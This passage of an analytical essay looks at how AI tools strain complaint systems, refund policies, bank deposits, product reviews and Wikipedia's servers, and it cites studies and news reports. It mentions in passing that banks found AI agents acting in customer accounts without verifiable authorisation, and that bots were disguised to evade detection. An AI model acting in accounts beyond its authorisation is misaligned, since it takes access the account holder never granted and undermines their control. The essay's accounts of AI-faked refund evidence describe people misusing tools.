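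But the people who struggle most with forms may be the least likely to use AI. Cohen-Sasson found that among plaintiffs without lawyers, the share who got the court fee waived because they couldn't afford it fell from 42% to 36% after ChatGPT's release. The new plaintiffs were apparently somewhat better off than the people who had already been suing without a lawyer.

New hurdles could make this worse. In February 2026 the CFPB added pages of warnings to its complaint form, and NCLC (2026), a consumer group, says people must also agree to legally dubious statements about their eligibility. According to National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt*, critics fear that this will deter older and poorer people in particular. Someone who files complaints all day at a credit repair company will soon learn to click past the warnings, but a pensioner who sees them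 once may take them seriously and give up. The CFPB later required people who open an account to confirm an email address and a mobile number. This seems better aimed, since it is a small chore for one person and a larger one for a company with thousands of invented customers.

### What institutions owe the people they now hear from

An institution should first find out whether the new complaints are justified. The CFPB could investigate a random sample of a few hundred and publish the results, which would be more informative than the share of complaints that companies chose to settle. If complaints double and the same proportion are justified, either companies are treating people worse or the agency used to hear from only half the people it should have helped.

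When those people have a legal right to an answer, the institution should have enough staff to give one. But the CFPB lost nearly 40% of its workforce between January 2025 and July 2026. Some governments also budget on the assumption that many people won't claim benefits. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* notes that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on past claims. If AI helps the rest to claim, the government will have to find more money or reduce the benefit. Voters could at least see a reduction, and it wouldn't fall only on people who are bad at forms.

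Extra staff aren't always available, since only Congress can create more federal judgeships, for example. Simpler rules can help. A short form, like the one-page form in California's small claims courts, takes less time to write and read, and leaves less room for an AI to add padding. A complicated civil rights case won't fit on one page, but a dispute about whether someone owes a particular debt often might. Fewer people would need to complain to the CFPB if credit bureaus corrected mistakes properly when people first reported them.

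If an institution still can't deal with everything it receives, it should ration its time openly. A council could read one objection from each resident, let residents revise their objections until the deadline, and set a page limit that an officer can waive for a good reason. The law may have to change first, since planners currently have to read everything. The usual alternative is a queue, which can exclude people even though it looks fair because everyone joins it. Deshpande and Li found that after some benefit offices closed, crowding at the remaining ones did more to keep disabled people from getting benefits than the longer journey did. An institution that lets its backlog grow may therefore shut out the same people its paperwork used to.

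Fees are quicker to introduce, and the Australian government has considered bringing them back for freedom of information requests after a wave of AI-generated ones. But a fee deters poor people with good requests more than rich people with bad ones, and it doesn't limit length. German social courts have received some letters of more than 4,000 pages. A page limit would have stopped those without charging people who wrote shorter ones.

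## Refunds and other terms priced on most customers not bothering

Shops and banks, unlike courts and planning departments, can withdraw an offer if too many people take it up. Until they do, they have to guess how many customers will use it, and some of their terms only make sense if most customers don't bother.

### What a generous refund costs

Suppose a shop sells an item for $40 and refunds anyone who reports a fault, without asking for the item back. If 3% of buyers claim, refunds cost the shop an average of $1.20 a sale. If 9% claim, they cost $3.60, and a shop that made $2 profit on each sale at the 3% rate loses 40 cents instead.

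The shop could raise its price. To earn as much per sale as before, it would have to charge about $42.64, because it would also have to refund the higher price to everyone who claims. Customers who never claim would pay the extra $2.64 too.

It could also check claims. If a check costs $8 and is always right, checking saves money once more than one claim in five is false, because each false claim it stops saves $40.

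Or the shop could stop offering refunds without returns and ask for the item back. Suppose three buyers in every hundred receive a faulty item, and each return costs the shop $10 in postage and handling. Requiring returns then costs it 30 cents a sale. If each false claim costs the shop $40, one in every hundred sales costs it 40 cents a sale. If requiring returns deters everyone who would lie, it saves the shop money once false claims would otherwise exceed three in every 400 sales.

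This assumes the extra claims are false. Some may come from people who used to put up with a faulty item because complaining was too much trouble, and checking those claims would only confirm that the shop owes the money. AI agents could add to both false and valid claims, depending partly on whether they check that a fault is real before reporting it.

### Refund-only shopping in China

The Chinese shopping platform Pinduoduo introduced "refund-only" in 2021. Buyers who complained about an item could keep it and get their money back, and the platform could order the refund even if the merchant objected. Taobao, JD.com and Douyin had adopted similar rules by early 2024. The rule suits very cheap goods, which can cost more to send back than they are worth, and it punishes merchants who sell shoddy goods. In the Workers' Daily article *AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？*, 肖 (2026) reports that the law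 professor Wu Shenkuo considers the rule a reasonable attempt to make complaining easier, but thinks some platforms then favoured buyers too heavily when judging the evidence.

The platforms had little reason to refuse refunds, because they made the decision and the merchants paid. Each refund earned the platform a shopper's goodwill at no cost. A shop that has to pay for its own refunds would be more careful about granting them.

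In April 2025, Chinese media reported that the main platforms, after long complaints from merchants and pressure from regulators, would stop ordering such refunds once a buyer had received the goods and would let merchants decide. Well before AI-made photographs became a regular news story, merchants were already complaining about buyers who simply lied, so AI can't have caused most of the abuse that led to the change.

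The change also seems to have been incomplete. In the Workers' Daily article from August 2026, a clothing seller called Li Ran describes a customer who wanted a refund because a garment didn't fit. They agreed that the customer would cut it up and keep the pieces, which saved the postage and left the customer very little to gain by lying about the size. But Li thought the photograph of the cut-up garment was fake. When she listed what was wrong with the photograph, the customer dropped the request, then made it again the next day. Li refused, and the platform refunded the customer anyway.

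A merchant who wins a dispute can still lose time worth more than the item. Wang Xinran, who sells porcelain, noticed that a buyer's photograph of a breakage was fake, and the buyer then threatened her. She got the courier to record a video of the packing, asked the police for advice and argued with the platform's customer service, and her shop listed nothing new for several days. Many merchants would rather give the refund, especially because an angry buyer can leave a bad review.

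### The Hengshan durians

央视新闻's *4个月下百余单，男子伪造水果腐烂恶意申请“仅退款”被判刑* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster CCTV, describes a buyer who went to prison for faking refund claims. The man, surnamed Tan, in Hengshan County, Hunan, ordered durians and large cherries online, used AI to make pictures that showed the fruit as rotten, claimed refunds, and sold the fruit. A platform noticed the pattern and went to the police in January 2026.

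Tan had placed more than 100 orders in four months. The court counted 60 durians and five boxes of cherries, worth just over 16,000 yuan (just over $2,000), so presumably the scheme had not worked on every order. He repaid the money before the verdict. The judge said the offence normally carried six to nine months in prison, possibly suspended, but Tan already had a fraud conviction from 2024. He received a year in prison and a fine of 5,000 yuan.

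AI had removed only part of the effort. Police found 75 phones in Tan's home, and he had to find buyers for the fruit, which he sold below its usual price. Even at full value, the fruit came to only about 4,000 yuan a month, which is not much for so much work. Someone who wants one free durian needs neither the phones nor the buyers. That person is also very unlikely to end up in court, because one durian is worth too little for a criminal case and a merchant would have little reason to sue over it.

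The fraud also affected Tan's neighbours. Several platforms classed the whole county as high-risk, and merchants who saw a Hengshan address refused to send durians or cherries there. A police officer said that for a time nobody in the county could buy them online.

### What return-fraud figures measure

The Hengshan case shows that such fraud happens. People usually estimate how common it is from retail industry figures, which measure something broader.

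The National Retail Federation, the main American retail trade body, worked with Appriss Retail, which sells software for deciding which returns to accept. They estimated that fraud made up 5.9% of the value of returned goods in 2020, 10.4% in 2022 and 13.7%, or $101 billion, in 2023. These are retailers' own estimates, and they include people who return a dress after wearing it once or return stolen goods for cash. More than half of the increase came by 2022, before most people had tools that could make a convincing fake photo of damaged goods. The federation reported a share of 9% in 2025, but it was working with a different partner, Happy Returns, so fraud may not have fallen.

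Happy Returns collects and inspects returned goods for online shops. WSB-TV's *Return fraud could be raising the prices you pay* (2026) describes the company's main worry as "decoy returns", where someone buys an item and sends back a similar, cheaper one. The company says it catches most fraud at its drop-off points. At the warehouse, workers photograph suspicious items, an AI system flags those that don't match, and a worker decides. A faked photograph won't fool someone holding the item, so figures on returned goods are of little use for measuring fraud that relies on faked photographs.

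The Merchant Risk Council, a trade body for companies that deal with online payments, surveyed merchants about refunds more directly, and 57% said that refund and policy abuse had increased over the past year. This figure counts merchants, not claims, so a merchant whose abuse rate rose from 1% to 1.1% counts the same as one whose rate tripled. It also doesn't separate AI from other causes. Jason Grunberg cites it in TechRadar's *AI image tools* as evidence that AI has made fraud more expensive. Grunberg is chief marketing officer of Forter, which sells fraud detection, and he adds that Forter stopped a $1.5 million operation over Christmas 2025 that relied on altered pictures of damage. That is one case, and Forter has a commercial interest in reporting it.

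None of these figures separates the effect of AI from other causes. A retailer could estimate that effect better by comparing claims supported only by a photograph with claims where staff saw the item. If AI pictures were the main cause, the photograph-only claims should have grown much faster.

### Who loses when sellers tighten up

The most obvious defence is to ask for the item back, which stops most people who want to keep what they bought but doesn't work for goods such as rotten fruit. It also puts off some honest customers, such as those who live far from a drop-off point or can't easily carry a parcel. The shop in the earlier example saves $40 whenever a customer with a faulty item gives up. Its accounts include that saving but not the customer's loss, so they make the rule look better than it is. Shops will therefore tend to require returns more often than they would if they counted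 both.

Customer histories let a shop be strict with some people and generous with the rest. Wu suggests that platforms approve small, ordinary claims automatically and have a person review large orders, new accounts and customers who often ask for refunds. That person could compare the claim with the merchant's photographs and the delivery records. This would have caught Tan without stopping fruit deliveries to a whole county. But newcomers and anyone who has had bad luck with several purchases would get the worst treatment, as newcomers already do on Freelancer.com and in open-source projects.

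Forter goes further by connecting accounts, devices and claims across many shops. A single claim may look innocent until someone sees the same device behind fifty others. But a customer the system wrongly suspects could have trouble at every shop that uses it, without knowing why. Suppose 1,000 people claim refunds and 100 of them are lying. A system that catches 90 of the liars and wrongly flags 5% of the honest customers will flag 135 people, and 45 of those, a third, will be honest. If the shop automatically refuses everyone flagged, the honest customers need a way to appeal to a human being. The Beijing judge Song Jian told CCTV that platforms shouldn't leave such decisions to an algorithm, and that merchants need a proper chance to present evidence too.

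Shorter deadlines, return fees and slower refunds are easier to introduce. Grunberg sells the alternative, but he is probably right that these measures hurt good customers.

A shorter deadline for claiming a refund mostly affects customers who discover a real fault late, because a forged photograph is as easy to send on the first day as on the thirtieth. Slow refunds are hardest on customers who need the money to buy a replacement.

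### Customers who pay for other people's bargains

AI agents can make an offer too expensive for a company without anyone lying or breaking its terms. A bank may offer generous card rewards because many customers let their points expire, and a broadband company may give a discount to anyone who threatens to leave because few people call. An agent could collect every reward and make every call.

The economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson explained in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006) why competition doesn't get rid of such terms. In their model, sellers offer a basic product and an expensive extra. Some customers overlook the extra when they choose a seller and then pay for it, while the others expect it and make a small effort to avoid it.

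Suppose a hotel room costs $100 to provide, and the hotel charges $40 for extras that cost it nothing. Half of the guests overlook these charges and end up paying them. Competition drives the price of the room down to $80, because the hotel earns another $20 per guest on average from the extras. An inattentive guest pays $120, while an attentive one pays $80 and spends $5 worth of effort avoiding the extras, for a total of $85.

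A rival could advertise a full price of $100 and warn everyone about the first hotel's extras. But a guest who heeds the warning can stay at the first hotel for $85, so the rival has paid to educate customers who then go elsewhere. Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing, and it gives both hotels good reason to say nothing about the extras.

AI agents change this because they can avoid the extras for anyone, without the guest having to learn about them. If they do so at no cost, the prices become:

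| Guests who still pay for extras | Price of the room | Total for guests who avoid extras | Total for guests who pay for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, before agents | $80 | $85, including effort | $120 |
| 20% | $92 | $92 | $132 |
| None | $100 | $100 | – |

Once everyone has an agent, guests are $2.50 better off on average, because half of them no longer spend $5 worth of effort. Those who used to be attentive lose $15, and those who used to be inattentive gain $20. But while only some guests have agents, those without one pay more than before.

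Consumer credit cards are profitable partly because some rewards go unredeemed, according to McKinsey's *The end of inertia*. *Who Pays For Your Rewards?* (Agarwal, Presbitero and colleagues, 2023) estimates that American reward cards move about $15 billion a year from less educated to more educated areas, and from poorer to richer ones. Cardholders who pay in full collect the rewards, while others run up interest. An agent could remind someone to pay, but it can't help a person who doesn't have the money, so part of this subsidy would survive even if everyone had an agent.

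### Idle money in bank accounts

The largest sums are in bank deposits. In September 2026 Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, suggested in *Is an Agentic Bank Run Coming?* that assistants such as Meta's Muse, released that month, could soon move households' cash automatically from checking accounts to accounts paying 3.3% to 5%. Checking accounts pay 0.1% on average, so a household moving $10,000 would earn at least $330 a year instead of $10. Slok warned that if every household did this, banks could lose the low-interest deposits they use to make loans, which would be a problem for the whole financial system.

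Shares in JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo each fell by about 3% in one day amid worries about the forecast, according to 金融界's *“智能体银行挤兑”要来了？* (2026), a Chinese report on it. The report also quotes the Bank of America analyst Ebrahim Poonawala, who points out that a chatbot can only tell customers they are earning too little on their money, whereas an agent can move it.

PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* (2026) cites a Financial Times estimate that customers of JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo keep about $1.6 trillion in accounts that earn them nothing. At 3.3%, that money would earn them about $53 billion a year if every household moved all of it. That is a very strong assumption, and customers need some of the money to pay bills. *AI agents are coming for your bank's easy money* (Mukherjee, 2026) reports McKinsey's base case, in which agents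 put $65 billion of banks' deposit income at risk worldwide. That is only slightly more than the $53 billion at three American banks, so McKinsey apparently expects most idle money to stay where it is.

Digital banking gives some idea of what happens when moving money gets easier. *Destabilizing Digital "Bank Walks"* (Koont, Santos and Zingales, 2023) found that when the Federal Reserve raised interest rates, deposits left banks with digital platforms faster than they left other banks, and the digital banks had to raise their own rates by more. Panics have also become faster. Silicon Valley Bank lost a quarter of its deposits in a day in March 2023, which people blamed partly on social media and digital banking, according to Bloomberg's *Banks Must Prepare for a High-Speed Run on Deposits* (2026). But those depositors were mainly companies afraid of losing uninsured money, not savers looking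 for a better rate.

However, customers have been able to move money from their phones for well over a decade, and they still leave $1.6 trillion earning nothing. *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) gives technical obstacles and customers' inertia as reasons not to expect a sudden exodus soon. An agent makes moving money less work, but customers still have to trust it with their bank accounts.

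Beliūnas (2026) argues in *The Agentic Bank Run is coming for banking’s cheapest money* that most of the cash agents move would stay in the banking system, so "bank run" may also be the wrong name for what Slok describes. When a saver moves $10,000 from one bank to another, the second bank can lend it, but has to pay more for it. Bank profits would therefore fall well before lending did. An individual bank could still fail if many agents reacted to the same news at once. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr raised this possibility in November, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

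International Business Times' *Banks are closing the door to AI agents* (2026) reports that some banks are keeping agents out. They have a legitimate reason, since Barr said that major banks had found agents trying to act in customers' accounts without verifiable authorisation. But blocking agents also protects the banks' cheap deposits, and customers can't easily tell which reason matters more. A bank worried only about security could offer a safe way for agents to connect. JPMorgan Chase is taking a different route with its own tool, Smart Cash, which aims to move clients' money automatically between checking accounts and higher-yielding investments, giving up some cheap deposits to keep the customer.

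### Refinancing a mortgage on time

American homeowners with a fixed-rate mortgage can usually replace it with a cheaper one when interest rates fall, but many are slow to do so. Two Morgan Stanley analysts, Adelson and Bacow (2026), say in *How AI Could Simplify the Mortgage Market* that only about 30% of borrowers who could cut their rate by a full percentage point did so in a given year. Fewer than half of borrowers asked more than one lender for a quote.

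Morgan Stanley's *The Overlooked AI Disruption in Home Financing* (2026) forecasts that agents could raise the share of borrowers who refinance each year to 60%. If everyone were equally likely to refinance each year and interest rates stayed low, about two-thirds of borrowers would refinance within three years at the old pace, and 94% at the new one. Much of the change would therefore be people refinancing sooner.

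If mortgage rates fell to 5.5%, Morgan Stanley expects an extra $2.1 trillion of refinancing and average savings of $3,583 a year for 1.2 million households. These two figures can't describe the same loans, because $2.1 trillion divided among 1.2 million households is $1.75 million each. Adelson mentions an extra $600 billion of lending, which would be a more believable $500,000 each. Bacow expects most of the effect in three to five years but is unsure how it will play out.

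The savings would come largely from investors who own the mortgages and lose a high-interest loan whenever somebody refinances. They would want compensation in advance, which Bacow estimates at about 0.1 percentage points of extra yield. If lenders passed this on in full, a new borrower with a $400,000 mortgage would pay roughly $400 more a year. Borrowers whose agents refinance at the right moment would still be much better off, but those who never refinance would pay the extra $400 and get nothing for it.

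### Whether ending these subsidies does harm

In *Wall Street Just Admitted The Economy Relies On Theft*, the journalist David Sirota (2026) reads Slok's warning as an admission that the financial system depends on underpaying savers. "Theft" is too strong for an interest rate the bank publishes. But it is hard to see why a saver who would move money if it took no effort should leave it at 0.1% for the good of the system. If banks need cheap funding to make useful loans, the government could subsidise those loans openly, and voters could decide whether they were worth it.

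The subsidies also often flow in the wrong direction. The findings on reward cards are one example. In another, *Refinancing Cross-Subsidies in the Mortgage Market*, Fisher, Gavazza and colleagues found that British borrowers who were slow to refinance subsidised those who were quick, and that on balance the money went from poorer households to richer ones.

The effect on deposits is less clear, because customers with a lot of idle money help pay for everyone's free accounts. If banks lost that income and charged $10 a month instead, a customer with $300 would earn about $10 more in interest each year but pay $120 in fees. Anyone with less than about $3,750 would be worse off. Banks might find the money elsewhere, but a customer who keeps only a few hundred dollars has good reason to worry.

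Generous refunds are also easier to defend than hidden hotel charges. When few people abuse them, honest customers get their money back quickly and nobody ships a broken $5 lamp across the country. If false claims end the policy, honest customers lose something useful. If more customers who received faulty products start claiming refunds and the shop has to raise its prices, buyers at least see what the product really costs, and the shop has a stronger reason to sell fewer faulty ones.

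People who don't use agents are most at risk, because they keep paying for the extras while the discounts that came with them shrink. Governments can protect them by banning the worst of these terms. Since January 2022, Britain's financial regulator has barred home and motor insurers from charging renewing customers more than equivalent new customers. People who used to switch every year lost their introductory discounts, but loyal customers no longer need to use an agent or spend an afternoon on the phone to get the same price as new ones.

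## Product and business reviews

Shoppers rely so heavily on what earlier buyers wrote that a merchant may refund a doubtful claim to avoid a bad review. Those buyers had little to gain, since someone who spends five minutes describing a leaky kettle earns nothing and mainly helps strangers. This also makes reviews worth reading, because an ordinary customer has no reason to lie.

Sellers and their rivals both have a reason to post false reviews. But a plausible false review used to require someone to write it, an account to post it from and, on many shopping sites, a purchase. AI can do the writing, but the forger still has to buy the product on those sites, and an account with years of ordinary reviews still takes time or money to get. So how much AI helps a forger depends on how much of the time and money went into writing.

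### What a fake review cost on Amazon

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) studied private Facebook groups in which Amazon sellers recruited reviewers. A recruit bought the product, posted a five-star review and got a full refund from the seller. For about 15% of products, sellers also paid reviewers an average of $6.24 in cash. Many recruits never used the product or even opened the box. Between October 2019 and June 2020, research assistants identified about 1,500 products that sellers promoted this way.

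The seller loses the cost of making the product, plus sales tax, PayPal's fee and Amazon's commission. With a typical 8% commission, the fees and tax come to about 17.5% of the price. If λ is the seller's margin, meaning the share of the price left after making the product, a fake review pays for itself once it brings in this many extra sales:

(1.175 − λ) / (λ − 0.08)

For a $25 product with no cash payment to the reviewer, that gives:

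| Cost to make | Cost of one fake review | Profit on a genuine sale | Extra sales needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20.00 | $24.38 | $3.00 | 8.1 |
| $15.00 | $19.38 | $8.00 | 2.4 |
| $10.00 | $14.38 | $13.00 | 1.1 |
| $2.50 | $6.88 | $20.50 | 0.3 |

The price cancels out of the formula, so a $250 product with the same margin needs the same number of extra sales. Having to buy the product therefore deters sellers with thin margins much more than sellers whose goods cost almost nothing to make.

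AI hardly changes these figures. It might save the recruit ten minutes of writing, worth $3.33 at $20 an hour, but the seller still has to give away a product.

Paying for reviews helped sellers. Average ratings rose from 4.3 stars to 4.5 at their peak, the number of new reviews a week roughly doubled, and sales rose from about 16 units a week to about 20. Many sellers also cut prices and advertised more at the same time, so He and colleagues used a surge in review deletions to separate the effect of the reviews. Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual in mid-March 2020, around the time 74 of the products started recruiting reviewers. The sales rank of those products worsened by about 22%, while that of the other products improved by about 16%.

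The evidence here doesn't fit some economists' argument that fake reviews could work like advertising, by helping good new products get noticed. Only about 8% of the products had no reviews when the researchers first saw their sellers recruiting. After recruitment stopped, the share of one-star reviews rose, evidently because many buyers had expected something better. For products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days when recruitment started, the share passed 20% within two months of recruitment ending.

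### Can anyone tell?

Writing is a much larger part of what it takes to fake a review on sites that let anyone review a business than on sites that require a purchase. Readers of those open sites can't count on spotting fake reviews written by AI.

Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, showed 288 British adults 50 reviews of household goods. Half came from Amazon, and ChatGPT had written the other half to resemble them. The participants judged 50.8% of the reviews correctly, about the same as guessing. They were barely more likely to call a generated review fake (35.8%) than a human one (34.2%).

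They were especially wary of praise. They often mistook genuine five-star reviews for fakes, and they were more likely to believe a generated review if its rating was low. An unscrupulous business could exploit this by posting generated negative reviews of a competitor.

Seven language models did no better, with accuracy between 35.6% and 50%. Together they caught only 9% of the generated reviews, and one model classified every review as real. The models dated from early 2025 and had no special training for the task, and the test was small, with only 50 reviews. Newer models may be better at detection, but they are presumably better at writing reviews too. Meng and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which a model trained to detect generated reviews did well, and others in which detectors failed on text from an unfamiliar model.

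The experiment tested whether people could recognise machine-written reviews, not whether they could recognise false ones. A review that someone wrote by hand in exchange for a refund would have counted as real. A customer who tells a chatbot that the kettle began to leak after two weeks, then posts the tidied-up version, still gives other shoppers true and useful information. If the customer just asks for a nice review, the chatbot has little to work from except the product description. Shahidi and colleagues expect AI to make reviews more alike. If it does, even honest reviews may lose some of the odd details that make them helpful.

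### Why removals don't show what is left

Estimates of how many reviews are fake vary widely. Meng and colleagues cite a 2023 British government study that found at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping platforms was probably fake. *Fake and misleading reviews*, from the Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces British consumer law, gives a figure of "up to 50%" but credits it to an outside source, Truth Engine. That figure is only an upper limit, so the actual share could be much lower. Both figures include fake reviews written by people, so they don't show how many were written by AI.

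Running a detector over a site's reviews would help show how many were generated only if the detector's error rates were known. Meng and colleagues' participants would have flagged about 34% of the reviews on a site with no generated text and about 36% on a site where every review was generated. A detector that wrongly flags only 5% of human reviews would still flag 5% of the reviews on a site with no generated text.

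Platforms can use evidence besides the text, such as who posted each review and what else that person reviewed. He et al. saved Amazon reviews as they appeared and later checked which had been deleted. Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews for products that had recruited reviewers. Yelp's software filters out about 16% of all its reviews, according to an older figure in the American Association for Physician Leadership's *How Fake Customer Reviews Do and Don't Work*.

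Neither percentage shows how many fakes remain. A platform that removes 1,000 reviews may have caught 90% of 1,111 fakes or 10% of 10,000, and some of the 1,000 may be honest. If it removes twice as many the next year, fraud may have increased or detection may have improved. A platform could learn more by thoroughly investigating a random sample of the reviews still on the site.

Amazon took more than 100 days on average to delete a review, and half of the deletions took longer than 53 days, whereas the typical recruiting campaign lasted six days. The products kept most of their improved position in search results for at least two months after the campaign. He and colleagues suggest that Amazon could punish sellers by moving their products down the results.

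### Fake-review law in America and Britain

The US Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) rule against fake reviews took effect on 21 October 2024. Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026) explains that it forbids writing, buying or selling reviews, including AI-written ones, that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists or what they experienced. A customer who uses a chatbot to help describe a real experience therefore isn't breaking the rule. The rule also bans paying for a particular opinion, hiding a reviewer's connection to the company, and using groundless legal threats to suppress bad reviews.

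Each violation carries a penalty of up to $53,088, so 100 fake reviews could in theory cost $5.3 million. Enforcement began slowly. The FTC's first public step was to send ten warning letters in December 2025. On the same day it cancelled an earlier settlement with an AI company because it had decided that the company wasn't responsible for fake reviews, according to DLA Piper's *FTC issues consumer review warning letters and vacates AI consent order* (2025).

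The first big case under the rule concerned TruHeight, which sold supplements that it claimed would make children taller. In April 2026 the FTC alleged that TruHeight's employees had written several thousand five-star reviews on its website, and that automated accounts posing as real people had praised it on social media. The settlement was for $4 million, part of which the FTC suspended because the company and its owners couldn't pay. The campaign group Truth in Advertising writes in *There Should Be a Price to Pay for Knowingly Lying to Consumers* that, according to the complaint, AI chatbots generated some of the reviews. The FTC's own announcement attributes the reviews to employees, vendors and customers who were offered free or discounted products, and doesn't say that chatbots generated any.

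In May the Justice Department and the Illinois attorney general sued Premium Home Service, seeking civil penalties, according to Inside Privacy's *Consumer Reviews Rule*. In November the clothing retailer Shein agreed to pay $100 million to settle several allegations, including that it had misled customers about product reviews. The settlement bars Shein from suppressing negative reviews. Shein admitted no liability, according to D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*.

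In Britain, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the CMA fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. The CMA first checked more than 100 websites that publish reviews and wrote to 54 firms, 90% of which made changes (Taylor Wessing, 2026). In March 2026 it opened its first formal fake-review cases under the Act, which concern Autotrader, Feefo, Dignity, Just Eat and Pasta Evangelists (TLT, *CMA steps up its crackdown on fake and misleading reviews*, 2026). All five were still open in October, when Cochrane, who runs the CMA's consumer protection work, promised an update within months (*Direct consumer enforcement*, 2026). Cochrane also expects businesses that host reviews to have effective systems for preventing misleading ones.

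Most of this enforcement has little to do with AI. The British cases involve issues such as discounts in exchange for reviews and whether bad reviews count towards a company's star rating, and TruHeight apparently got many of its reviews from its own staff. The law may also be hard to enforce against many sellers. When He and colleagues could trace the seller of a product with bought reviews, the seller was in China 84% of the time.

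### Purchases and track records

Many shopping sites label a review "verified purchase" if the reviewer bought the product there. The label alone is weak evidence that a review is honest. For the products in He and colleagues' study, 98% of the reviews that Amazon deleted had the label, compared with 96% of those that stayed up.

Requiring a purchase is still worthwhile because it makes forgers pay. It also protects sellers from competitors, who have to buy a product at full price from the rival they want to attack before they can post a bad review of it. On a site where anyone can review a restaurant or a plumber, an agent can write the same attack for almost nothing. Since Meng and colleagues' participants were worst at spotting fake negative reviews, AI may do more damage on such sites than on Amazon. A restaurant site could accept reviews only from people who had booked or paid through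 it, but it would lose honest reviews from walk-in customers who paid cash.

Even a real customer's rating can mislead if it is collected before the product arrives. An FTC order bars the review site Sitejabber from presenting ratings as the views of people who had received a product when they hadn't. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Charges Consumer Review Platform with Misrepresenting Product Reviews* describes one business on the site that would have averaged 2.19 stars without the ratings Sitejabber collected through surveys.

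A reviewer's history can expose a fake review that looks genuine on its own. In the March 2020 purge, Amazon mostly removed reviews by particular people, whatever products they had reviewed, which suggests that it identified them by their histories. But the sellers on Facebook were already asking for reviewers with a history, and an agent could build one by posting sensible reviews of ordinary purchases. If a site gives more weight to reviewers with a good record, it also makes their accounts more valuable to sellers and reduces newcomers' influence.

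A site could also wait before letting a review affect a product's average. If Amazon had waited 53 days, half of the reviews it eventually deleted would never have counted. The drawback is that good new products would take longer to earn a rating, but shoppers could still read the reviews in the meantime.

### Who will write the honest ones?

AI also makes honest reviews easier to write, and on a site that requires a purchase it may help honest reviewers more than forgers. If a customer's time is worth $20 an hour, five minutes spent typing a review is worth $1.67. Dictating a sentence to an agent might take 15 seconds, worth about 8 cents. The forger with the $15 product still has to spend about $19.

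It is less clear whether customers will bother to write reviews if agents also do their shopping. Shahidi and colleagues point out that an agent can read every review of a product, whereas a person has to skim. But people who never read reviews may be less inclined to write them. If so, agents would have fewer reviews worth reading. This is still speculation, since people have only recently begun to let agents shop for them.

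Agents could also report what happened after a purchase. An agent that handles someone's orders may have a record of whether the parcel came late, and whether the customer returned the product or bought it again. If agents reported this for every purchase, sellers would find it much harder to distort the average.

Suppose a product has 1,000 buyers who would give it 3.5 stars on average, but only 20 write a review. The seller can raise the average to 4.25 by buying 20 fake five-star reviews, which cost about $390 at $19.38 each. If all 1,000 buyers' agents report, the same 20 fakes raise the average only to 3.53. To reach 4.25, the seller would need 1,000 fakes, which would cost about $19,400.

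An agent can't taste the coffee or tell whether the shoes pinch, so it would still have to ask the buyer. Its reports would also depend on the honesty of the company that runs it. A company that earns a commission from a shop has a reason to leave returns out of its agent's reports, much as a shop has a reason to hide its bad reviews. When Meta launched its Muse assistant in Britain in November 2026, the CMA (2026) said that consumer law applies to such agents, and that companies mustn't mislead the people who use them or leave out key information. This protects the agent's user, but strangers who rely on its reports may need protection too, as may buyers who don't want a record of every purchase and return to be shared.

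## Websites and software shared freely on the expectation of human visitors

Wikipedia's editors, museums that put their photographs online and programmers who write free software give strangers far more than the few minutes of unpaid work that go into a review. They can afford to let everyone in because people read slowly. A visitor might look at thirty pages in an evening, which costs the site almost nothing. A few visitors give something back by correcting a mistake, donating, reporting a bug or hiring the author.

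A crawler, a program that copies websites page by page, can request thousands of pages in the time a person takes to read one. Search engines have used crawlers since the 1990s, but they sent readers to the sites in return. AI companies also use crawlers to collect text for training models. Their assistants also fetch pages when a user asks a question, and that user then has little reason to visit the site. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that Google users clicked a link inside an AI summary only 1% of the time.

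### What crawlers cost Wikipedia

The nonprofit Wikimedia Foundation hosts Wikipedia and Wikimedia Commons, a free library of 144 million images, videos and other files. Three of its staff wrote in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) that demand for this material had grown significantly since the beginning of 2024. Engadget's *Wikipedia is struggling with voracious AI bot crawlers* puts the growth in bandwidth for multimedia downloads at 50% and attributes it to crawlers, not readers.

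Crawlers also request pages that cost more to deliver. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages in data centres around the world, where they cost little to deliver. People mostly read those pages, but crawlers request everything, including articles that nobody has opened for months, which have to come from the main data centre. According to the IETF's *Bot traffic at Wikimedia*, bots account for 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic. If both figures cover the same kinds of request, a bot's page view is about three and a half times as likely as a person's to be expensive. The figures also include ordinary search engines, so not all of this bot traffic comes from AI companies.

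Pew Research Center counted more than 88 billion automated views of Wikipedia in 2025, nearly half the number of human views in an average year. Both are hard to count exactly because some bots are disguised as people. In May 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation noticed unusually heavy traffic, apparently from human readers in Brazil, and improved its detection system. heise online's *Wikipedia* reports that some of these apparent readers were bots designed to avoid detection.

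With the new system, human page views over several months of 2025 were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. The Foundation's Marshall Miller, quoted by FlowingData, blamed generative AI and social media. The comparison can't separate their effects, and if the 2024 figures still include bots that the new system would catch, the real fall was smaller.

A University of Washington paper found that AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results, reduced visits to Wikipedia from search by about 5%. Southern (2026) reports in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* that Google disputes the measure. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* reports that the Wikimedia Foundation fears fewer visits will mean fewer volunteers and donors. Whether that happens depends on which visitors stop coming, because someone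 who reads a whole article and might notice a mistake is more likely to become an editor than someone who only wants the date of a battle.

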